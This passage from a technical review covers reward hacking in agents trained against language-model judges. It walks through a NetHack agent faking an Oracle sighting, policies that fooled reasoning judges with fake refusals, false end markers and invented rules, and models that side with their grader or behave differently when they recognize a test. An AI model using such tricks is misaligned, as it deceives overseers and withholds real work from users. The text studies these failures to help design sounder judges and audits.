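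Hu, Van Durme and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Online Learning in LM Agents via Hindsight Trajectory Rewriting*, had a language model change the route as well as the goal. Their method, ECHO, asks the model which goals the agent could have reached, given what it saw, and how. In one example, the agent failed to pick up a grey key but saw a grey star, and the model wrote a three-step plan for fetching the star. If ECHO already has a plan for a goal, it keeps the shorter of the old and new plans.

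In the test, GPT-4o played XMiniGrid, a grid game like the key-and-door game, using a text description of the agent's surroundings. In each of ten worlds, it received 16 requests in turn, each to fetch one of four objects. The objects stayed in the same places, so what the agent saw while looking for one could help it find another. With ECHO, its average reward was 80% higher than without any memory and 42% higher than with the next best method.

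The researchers also tested the rewritten plans by giving 40 of them to the agent, which reached the goal 34 times. In four of the six failures, the agent didn't follow the plan. In the other two, the plan contained impossible steps.

ECHO stores its plans as text for the agent to read and trains no weights. A designer could turn such plans into training data by having the agent carry out each one and keeping the recordings of successful attempts. Running a plan in the game would supply the exact actions and show whether the plan works.

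### Imagined trajectories in RL-SaLLM-F

Tu and colleagues, whose work on comparing robot movements came up earlier, also had the language model write better movements itself. They call the method RL-SaLLM-F, for reinforcement learning from self-augmented language-model feedback. The policy doesn't imitate the written movements. They serve only to train the reward model, in four steps:

1. GPT-4o-mini compares two segments of the robot's recent attempts in both orders, and the program keeps the pair only if the answers agree.
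2. GPT-4o-mini writes a new segment that starts from the same position as the better one but comes closer to the goal. The prompt asks for smooth movement and for the arm to reach the object before pushing it.
3. The program checks the length and format of the new segment and labels it as preferred to the one it came from. It doesn't ask for another verdict.
4. The reward model trains on both kinds of pair, and the policy trains on the predicted rewards.

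The imagined segments help most early in training, when the judge would otherwise have only failures to compare. An imagined segment can show the robot's arm pressing the button long before the robot has done so.

Discarding conflicting answers worked better than recording them as ties. Early in training, GPT-4o-mini often invented differences between similar segments, and keeping those pairs made the reward model worse. The full method's labels agreed with the button task's own reward 72.3% of the time, compared with 63.1% without the reversed question.

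RL-SaLLM-F performed about as well as PEBBLE, which learned from labels that a program computed from the task's own reward. On two tasks, RL-SaLLM-F also matched an agent trained directly on that reward. In three simulated mazes, its average test score was 39.3, compared with 36.8 for PEBBLE, although PEBBLE scored higher in the maze without obstacles. A run on a robot task cost about $2.19 in model calls.

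The imagined segments seem to be why labels with so many errors could compete with correct ones. Without the imagined segments, success rates on the robot tasks were notably poor. With only the imagined pairs, the policy improved quickly at first but often became unstable later. The imagined segments also scored higher on the task's own reward than the ones GPT-4o-mini had preferred among the robot's attempts.

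### Trajectories that could never happen

A language model that writes coordinates can imagine a segment in which an arm jumps across the table or moves a drawer without touching it. Tu and colleagues argue that this does little harm, because the reward model scores each state separately. If an imagined segment ends with the drawer open, the reward model learns to score an open drawer highly, regardless of how it opened.

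This argument works for the goal but less well for the route. Suppose a language model writes a path through a grid game that goes straight through a wall to the door. The reward model learns to give high rewards to every square on that path. The rewards inside the wall don't matter, because the agent can never stand there. But the square in front of the wall also gets a high reward, and an agent that stays there makes no progress.

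The automatic label carries another risk. For a pair with a written segment, the loss is

$$\text{loss} = \log\left(1 + e^{R_{\text{real}} - R_{\text{written}}}\right)$$

where R is the sum of predicted rewards in each segment. Anything that distinguishes written segments from real ones can lower this loss. If the language model tends to move the arm in unusually even steps, the reward model may learn to reward even steps. The order check can't prevent this, because the program never asks whether the written segment is better.

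In *PRIMT*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested RL-SaLLM-F on harder robot tasks, such as stacking cubes and inserting a peg, and found that it struggled early in training. They concluded that the assumption behind its automatic labels becomes "highly misleading" when good movements are hard to write out number by number. In their own method, a language model writes code for each stage of the movement. Running the code from different starting positions produces trajectories, which models then judge like any others.

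They also have the language model make a good trajectory slightly worse, for example by delaying the gripper at one important moment. If a further check confirms that the edited version is worse, the reward model trains on an extra loss:

$$\sum_{t \in \text{edited}} \log\left(1 + e^{\,r'_t - r_t}\right) + \sum_{t \notin \text{edited}} \left(r_t - r'_t\right)^2$$

Here r_t is the predicted reward at step t of the original, and r′_t is the reward at the same step of the edited version. The loss pushes the rewards apart where the two versions differ and keeps them equal elsewhere. This gives the reward model information about which step mattered, which comparisons of whole trajectories don't provide. Removing the edited trajectories made the final policies clearly worse, while removing the trajectories from code mainly slowed early learning. Across eight simulated tasks, the full method was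 competitive with scripted labels and did better on two. As with RL-SaLLM-F, a limitation is that the experiments cover robots rather than commercial games.

Impossible trajectories do more damage when a policy learns directly from them, because it may copy actions that don't have the effects described. *Language Model Augmented Decision Transformer for Multi-Task Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore trains the language model on how the environment responds to actions before the model writes any trajectories. It also trains the model to fill gaps in recorded trajectories, continue them from the first step, and reconstruct them backwards from the last.

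A designer can also test each trajectory before training on it. *Vision in the Era of Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a robot system that replays imagined trajectories in a simulator and filters them by the results. This should be easier in a video game, which already simulates its own world. A program can load a saved position, carry out the actions the model wrote, and keep the recording only if they produce the expected result. But the model would have to write actions, and RL-SaLLM-F writes only positions. In a game with random events, such as NetHack, the program would also need to save the state of the random number generator, or a good plan could fail through bad luck.

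## Agents that learn to exploit their judge

A check built into a game can be wrong too, and a skilled agent may find the error. In NetHack's Oracle task, an agent earns a reward of 50 for finding a character called the Oracle, and no method before Motif had made meaningful progress without human demonstrations. Motif agents trained on both the task reward and the language model's message reward succeeded 30% of the time, but mostly by making their game character hallucinate the Oracle, which the check accepted. The Oracle lives below the fifth level of the dungeon, and Klissarov and colleagues saw that the agent almost never went past the first.

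### Hallucinating the Oracle

The agent had learned to make the game display an Oracle where there was none:

1. It stays alive, for thousands of turns if necessary, until it meets a yellow mold, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen.
2. It kills the mold and eats the corpse at once, which makes the character hallucinate. The game now draws monsters as characters from other parts of the dungeon.
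3. It finds another monster and doesn't attack, even if the monster attacks first.
4. The monster's appearance keeps changing. If the agent survives and the hallucination lasts long enough, the monster eventually looks like the Oracle. The program that checks the task detects an Oracle nearby and counts a success.

The mistake was in the game's own reward, which depended on what a nearby character looked like. The language model's reward taught the agent the skills to fight and stay alive, and it may also have led the agent to the trick. The messages with the highest predicted rewards included several about killing weak monsters and two that offer the player a corpse to eat, and an agent that often kills and eats monsters will sooner or later eat a yellow mold. After that, the task reward dominated, because the team's weights made finding the Oracle count 5,000 times as much as a new message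 with a reward of 1.

Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition". Two rewards that each lead to acceptable behaviour on their own can produce unwanted behaviour when an agent trains on their sum. Agents trained only on the task reward never found the trick, and agents trained only on the message reward received no reward for completing the task.

The task reward was wrong from the start, although the term could suggest that the combination created the fault. The reward seemed harmless because agents trained on it alone were too weak to collect it. A stronger learning algorithm might have found the same trick without a language model. Similarly, in the highway simulation, only the larger networks learned to stop the car before it merged.

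Klissarov and colleagues also found that rewording the judge's prompt, while keeping nearly the same meaning, could change the agent's behavior. The two versions produced agents of similar strength on the score task, but on the Oracle task, the agent trained with the new wording went down the dungeon to look for the real Oracle. The wording affects which messages the judge prefers, and those preferences determine the reward, which influences the kind of success the agent reaches first. A designer comparing the two prompts could hardly have predicted which one would lead to the exploit. The new prompt also left the flaw in the check, which would still have accepted a hallucinated Oracle.

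The team repaired the check by requiring the agent to stand next to the Oracle without hallucinating. Agents trained on both rewards still solved this version, but less often. Agents trained on messages alone did only slightly better than agents without Motif. The original success rate therefore overstated how well Motif agents could find the Oracle, although some of the ability was real.

### Predicting which flaw a policy will exploit

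The language model that rated the messages also had flaws. For example, Klissarov and colleagues noticed that it tended to prefer longer messages. Testing a judge can reveal many such flaws, but it can't show which ones a policy will exploit.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied this question on mathematics problems. The policy, a small language model called Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, wrote solutions. A second language model, the judge, compared each answer with the correct one, and its verdict was the only reward. Some judges accept certain answers that contain no mathematics. Before training, Lyu and colleagues measured how often the policy produced each of 14 known kinds of such answers, which they call patterns, and how often the judge wrongly accepted each one.

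Training can reinforce a pattern only when the policy produces it and the judge rewards it. The expected number of rewarded responses per training step is the pattern's exposure:

$$\text{exposure} = N \times \hat p \times \text{FPR}$$

N is the number of responses per step (256 in these experiments). The propensity p̂ is the share of responses that consist of the pattern, and FPR is the judge's false-positive rate for it.

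Suppose a judge accepts pattern A 60% of the time and pattern B 90% of the time. Pattern B looks like the worse flaw. But if the policy produces A in 2% of its responses and B in only 1%, the exposures are

$$256 \times 0.02 \times 0.6 \approx 3.1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 256 \times 0.01 \times 0.9 \approx 2.3$$

If a pattern takes hold after 500 rewarded responses and these rates stay constant, A takes hold at about step 163 and B at about step 217. In the actual runs, the patterns took hold after 234 to 804 rewarded responses. The rates also rose during training, because every reward makes a pattern more frequent.

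Only 19 of the untrained policy's 174,760 responses matched any of these patterns, so Lyu and colleagues planted the patterns in advance. They fine-tuned the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers after replacing some of them with patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples, and they rotated these shares across three versions of the policy. In total, about a quarter of the examples were patterns.

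They then trained the policy against seven judges. They counted a run as exploited if the share of wrong but accepted answers of one kind rose by at least five percentage points and the increase persisted at the next evaluation.

| Runs | Runs with exploitation | Exposure named the first pattern | False-positive rate named the first pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main runs | 12 of 36 | 12 | 6 |
| Only two patterns planted | 6 of 6 | 6 | 2 |
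| One pattern blocked by a rule | 4 of 4 | 3 | 0 |

Propensity alone predicted the first pattern in only 2 of the 12 main runs. In 5 of the 12, the winning pattern had neither the highest propensity nor the highest false-positive rate.

The runs with two patterns are a stricter test because Lyu and colleagues chose each pair so that exposure predicted one pattern and either propensity or the false-positive rate predicted the other. The patterns made up only 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples, which is closer to the contamination that ordinary training data might have.

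Exposure predicts only the first exploit. In several runs, a pattern that the judge accepted more often later replaced the first one.

The results also show that a judge's overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether policies will exploit it. One of the judges was a version of another, fine-tuned to check answers. It was more accurate than the original (97.9% compared with 93.3%), but on hard problems policies exploited it in all three runs and exploited the original in only one. The fine-tuned judge's errors were concentrated on patterns that ordinary answers rarely contain.

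### Why only hard problems led to exploitation

All the exploitation in the main runs occurred on problems that the original policy had solved only once or twice in eight attempts. The explanation probably lies in how the learning algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), calculates advantages. The policy answers each problem eight times. GRPO takes the reward of each response, subtracts the average of the group and divides by the group's standard deviation. If the judge accepts a share q of the eight responses, with a reward of 1 for each, an accepted response has the advantage

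$$\frac{1-q}{\sqrt{\tfrac{8}{7}\,q(1-q)}} = \sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

On a hard problem, an exploit may be the only one of the eight responses in its group that the judge accepts, which gives it an advantage of 2.47. On an easy problem where the judge accepts six of the eight, an accepted exploit has an advantage of 0.54. In the experiments, the vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of the responses on hard problems and about two thirds on easy ones, so an accepted exploit's advantage was about 2.6 times as large on hard problems.

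A pattern's average advantage is positive only if the judge accepts it more often than it accepts the policy's responses overall. The judge accepts pattern A 60% of the time, so training reinforces it on hard problems, where the overall acceptance rate is about 20%. On easy problems with an overall rate of 64%, training slightly discourages it because an honest attempt is more likely to earn the reward.

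Lyu and colleagues compared 12 pairs of runs that differed only in their problem set. In seven pairs, exploitation occurred on the hard problems but not on the easy ones, and the reverse never happened. Some patterns failed to spread on easy problems despite exposures as high as 9.4, while exploited patterns on hard problems had exposures as low as 1.92. The two sets also differed in where the problems came from, so difficulty may not explain the whole effect.

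### Judges that reason before scoring

Some judges write out their reasoning before giving a score, which usually makes their verdicts more accurate. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a policy trains against such a judge.

The policies were small language models that learned to follow general requests, such as writing an essay. Since these requests have no single correct answer, Liu and colleagues used a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as the standard. They trained smaller judges to reproduce its scores from 0 to 9. Some judges gave only a score, while others reasoned first. The policies then trained on the small judges' scores for up to 1,200 steps, and gpt-oss-120b scored their answers to 1,000 new requests.

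Most policies trained with judges that did not reason eventually received the maximum score of 9 from those judges, but by the end of training the large judge gave them much worse scores. Training with larger judges, of up to 14 billion parameters, delayed this decline but did not prevent it. Penalizing the policy for moving away from its original behaviour also failed, as did giving the small judge a list of criteria that the large judge had written for each request.

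With reasoning judges, the large judge's scores kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. By this measure, reasoning seemed to have solved the problem.

Liu and colleagues then read the answers and found that the most successful policy, trained from Llama 3.1 8B, no longer did what users asked. When asked for an essay on personal habits, it wrote a refusal on the grounds that platform policy forbade writing text. It then added a false end-of-answer marker, a statement praising the refusal as correct, and a made-up rule banning exactly this request. The researchers inspected 100 answers and found the same strategy in all of them.

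The large judge kept giving these answers high scores even after the team rewrote the judge's instructions several times to warn against the trick. The trick also worked on another judge, GPT-4.1, in the public Arena-Hard benchmark. In creative writing, GPT-4.1 preferred the policy's answers to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time.

A policy trained on pairwise comparisons learned instead to add requirements to the user's request and meet them in its own answer. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these as the user's own and marked down the competing answer for not meeting them. On the benchmark's hard prompts, this policy scored 86.2%, almost the same as OpenAI's o3 at 86.8%.

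The small judges' accuracy on fixed examples poorly predicted whether policies would learn to exploit them. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with the large judge, a reasoning judge with 4 billion parameters scored 85.9 and a non-reasoning judge with 14 billion scored 87.8. Yet the large judge gave high scores only to policies trained with the reasoning judge.

The reasoning judges had learned from the large judge's written reasoning. When judges learned to reason without those examples, the policies trained against them showed ordinary reward hacking, and the large judge's scores for them fell. Copying the reasoning may have also copied the large judge's weaknesses, so that a policy that learned to fool the small judge could fool both. Liu and colleagues did not test this explanation directly. The policies trained from the two Qwen models did not reach the same scores on Arena-Hard,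 so the size of the effect also depends on the policy.

### Models that side with their grader

A policy can learn tricks like these by trial and error, without any concept of a judge. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) distinguishes reward hacking from reward-seeking, in which a model chooses its actions by reasoning about what would earn a high reward. The boat in CoastRunners hacked its reward, but it was not reward-seeking because it had no concept of reward. A coding model that avoids cheating only because it expects the grader to notice is reward-seeking, even though it does not hack its reward.

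As long as the grader rewards the right behaviour, a reward-seeking model and one that wants to do what its developers intend act in the same way. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what a model believes about its grader. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of made-up documents, such as memos and news articles. One set of documents described a grader that prefers one style of code and users who prefer another. The second set reversed the preferences. The measure is the difference in how often the two copies use a feature f:

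$$R(\text{grader wants } f,\ \text{users don't}) - R(\text{users want } f,\ \text{grader doesn't})$$

If the first copy uses the feature 70% of the time and the second 30%, the difference is 40 percentage points in the grader's favour. The documents had to describe both parties because, in earlier tests where the documents described only one, models often inferred that everyone else shared that party's preference.

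Højmark and colleagues put these beliefs into the documents because a capable model may recognize a test when the prompt states what the grader wants. They also tried the method on models they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had learned to please.

They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run without safety training. In one test, the model had promised its supervisor to be honest but could complete the task only by breaking the promise. The documents said that the grader rewarded one of two behaviors, completing the task or being honest, and that OpenAI's leadership preferred the other.

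| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version was much more sensitive to what it believed the grader wanted. On 14 sets of coding tasks, the tendency to side with the grader also rose on average during training, though the amount varied by task. In a separate experiment with gpt-oss-120b, training the model to cheat on tests raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points.

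The result may not apply to every model trained this way. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate it on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Højmark and colleagues also acknowledge that an unnoticed difference between the documents could have favoured one party.

Whether reward-seeking develops may depend on how varied the training tasks are. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) presents a mathematical framework for the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

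Suppose training consists of 10,000 successful episodes, spread evenly over 10 games. A trick that works in only one game can be reinforced at most 1,000 times, while a habit of working out what the grader rewards can be reinforced up to 10,000 times. With 1,000 games, the limit for the trick falls to 10, while the limit for the habit stays at 10,000. *Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model, likewise found that enough variety can make reward-seeking dominate even if it is very rare at the start. These calculations assume that the model being trained already seeks reward occasionally, because training can't reinforce a strategy that never occurs.

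### What carries over to games

The hallucinated Oracle is the only one of these cases that comes from a game. The experiments on exposure, reasoning judges and reward-seeking all used language models that wrote text or code.

The idea behind exposure should carry over to games, because any policy has to reach a wrongly rewarded situation before training can reinforce the behavior. It also helps explain the Oracle task. The faulty check was the same for every agent, but Motif's message reward made the agent much more likely to reach a position where it could exploit the fault. The numerical thresholds would be different in a game, because PPO subtracts the return predicted by the value function instead of comparing eight attempts at the same problem. A false reward would therefore have a larger effect early in a difficult game, when the predicted return is close to zero.

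The tricks that fooled the reasoning judges require the agent to write text that the judge reads. A network that only moves and attacks can't make up a rule or praise its own play. But it could do something similar in a game that lets players type messages or name objects, if those words appear in the captions or on the screen that the judge sees. The agent can also influence the judge through its actions alone, as the simulated hand did when it blocked the camera's view of the object.

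A model can seek reward only if it can represent its grader. A small network trained from scratch on NetHack has no knowledge of graders and little opportunity to acquire any. SIMA 2 comes closer to meeting this condition because it is built on a language model, trains on many games and learns from another model's grades. There is no published evidence that SIMA 2 seeks reward, but its developers' experiments did not test for it.

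### Auditing the policy and judge before training

The experiments by Lyu and colleagues provide the best evidence for running an audit before training. Their audits took about 12 hours on one graphics processor, compared with about 175 hours for the main experiment. In 9 of the 10 runs in the last two rows of the table above, the first pattern that the policy exploited was the predicted one.

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) proposes a simpler score for comparing whole tasks before training. The score is the judge's false-positive rate multiplied by the share of the policy's answers that are wrong. With a false-positive rate of 30%, the score is 0.24 if the policy is right 20% of the time and 0.06 if it is right 80% of the time. Unlike exposure, it doesn't identify which flaw the policy will find.

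A game designer usually doesn't have a list of known patterns, but can let the starting policy play, collect the episodes that the judge accepts, and compare them with ground truth. The designer can then group the false positives by what happened in them and count each group to estimate that kind's exposure directly.

Auditing a sample of episodes before training works poorly for rare behaviour. If the starting policy produces an exploit once in 10,000 episodes, a sample of 1,000 has about a 90% chance of missing it. The Oracle exploit was probably even rarer before training, because the agent first had to learn to survive for thousands of turns. A designer would therefore need to repeat the audit as the policy improves.

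Blocking a judge's flaws one at a time helps little if many remain. In two runs, Lyu and colleagues added a rule that rejected the pattern the agent had exploited before. The agent then exploited a different one, and the first exploitation came only 10 steps later in one run and 20 in the other.

### Hidden checks during training

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* also recommends a check that neither the policy nor the judge ever sees and that has no effect on training. For a question with a known answer, a program can compare the policy's answer with the correct one. The quantity to monitor is

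$$\text{gap} = P(\text{judge accepts}) - P(\text{answer is correct})$$

If the acceptance rate rises but the share of correct answers doesn't, the policy is learning to persuade the judge. In the earlier invented example of convincing failures, the gap between the two would grow from 11 percentage points at the start to 65 after ten rounds.

A game makes such checks easier because it keeps an exact record of its state. In the Oracle task, a program could have recorded the dungeon level at each success. A success on the first level would have revealed the exploit, because the Oracle never lives there. A separate check of this kind exposed the decline in *GameBoyWorlds*.

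The hidden check should work differently from the judge. Liu and colleagues used a second, much larger language model as their check, and the policy learned to fool it without training on its scores. The check must also stay out of the reward. If a designer adds the dungeon level to the reward, for example, the policy will learn to satisfy that condition too, and the designer will need another independent check.

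Even a good hidden check may make a reward-seeking model look better than it is. Højmark and colleagues found that models sometimes recognized an evaluation and chose the answer they expected it to reward. Such a model could pass every check during testing and behave differently when it believes nobody is grading it.

### Updated and stronger judges

The Atari experiments with frozen reward models are evidence for updating the reward model throughout training. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that operate computers, describes WebRL, a system that does this by training its reward model on the current policy's attempts. According to the survey, keeping a judge reliable during long training is still an open problem.

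Updating the reward model helps only if the new labels are right. The people who labelled Atari clips could recognize a new trick and reject it, but in a system such as ONI the labels always come from the same language model. New labels can correct the reward model's mistakes in copying the judge, but they repeat the judge's own mistakes.

A judge can also gather its own evidence. The survey describes ProRe, in which a model sends another agent into the live environment to check the result instead of relying on a recording. In a game, such an agent could open the inventory to see whether the item is there. In SmartSnap, the policy itself collects screenshots to prove that it completed the task. This gives the judge less to read, but the policy chooses what the judge sees and could learn to pick misleading screenshots.

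A larger judge isn't necessarily safer. In tests by Lyu and colleagues, a 35-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.6 rejected nearly all of the 14 patterns but accepted one on 84.7% of problems. If a policy produced that pattern in 4% of its responses, the exposure would be about 8.7, well above the level at which exploitation began in other runs. The judge that held up best in training, xVerify, has only half a billion parameters and specializes in comparing an answer with the correct one. It accepted each pattern on at most 0.4% of problems, and no policy exploited it in its six runs.
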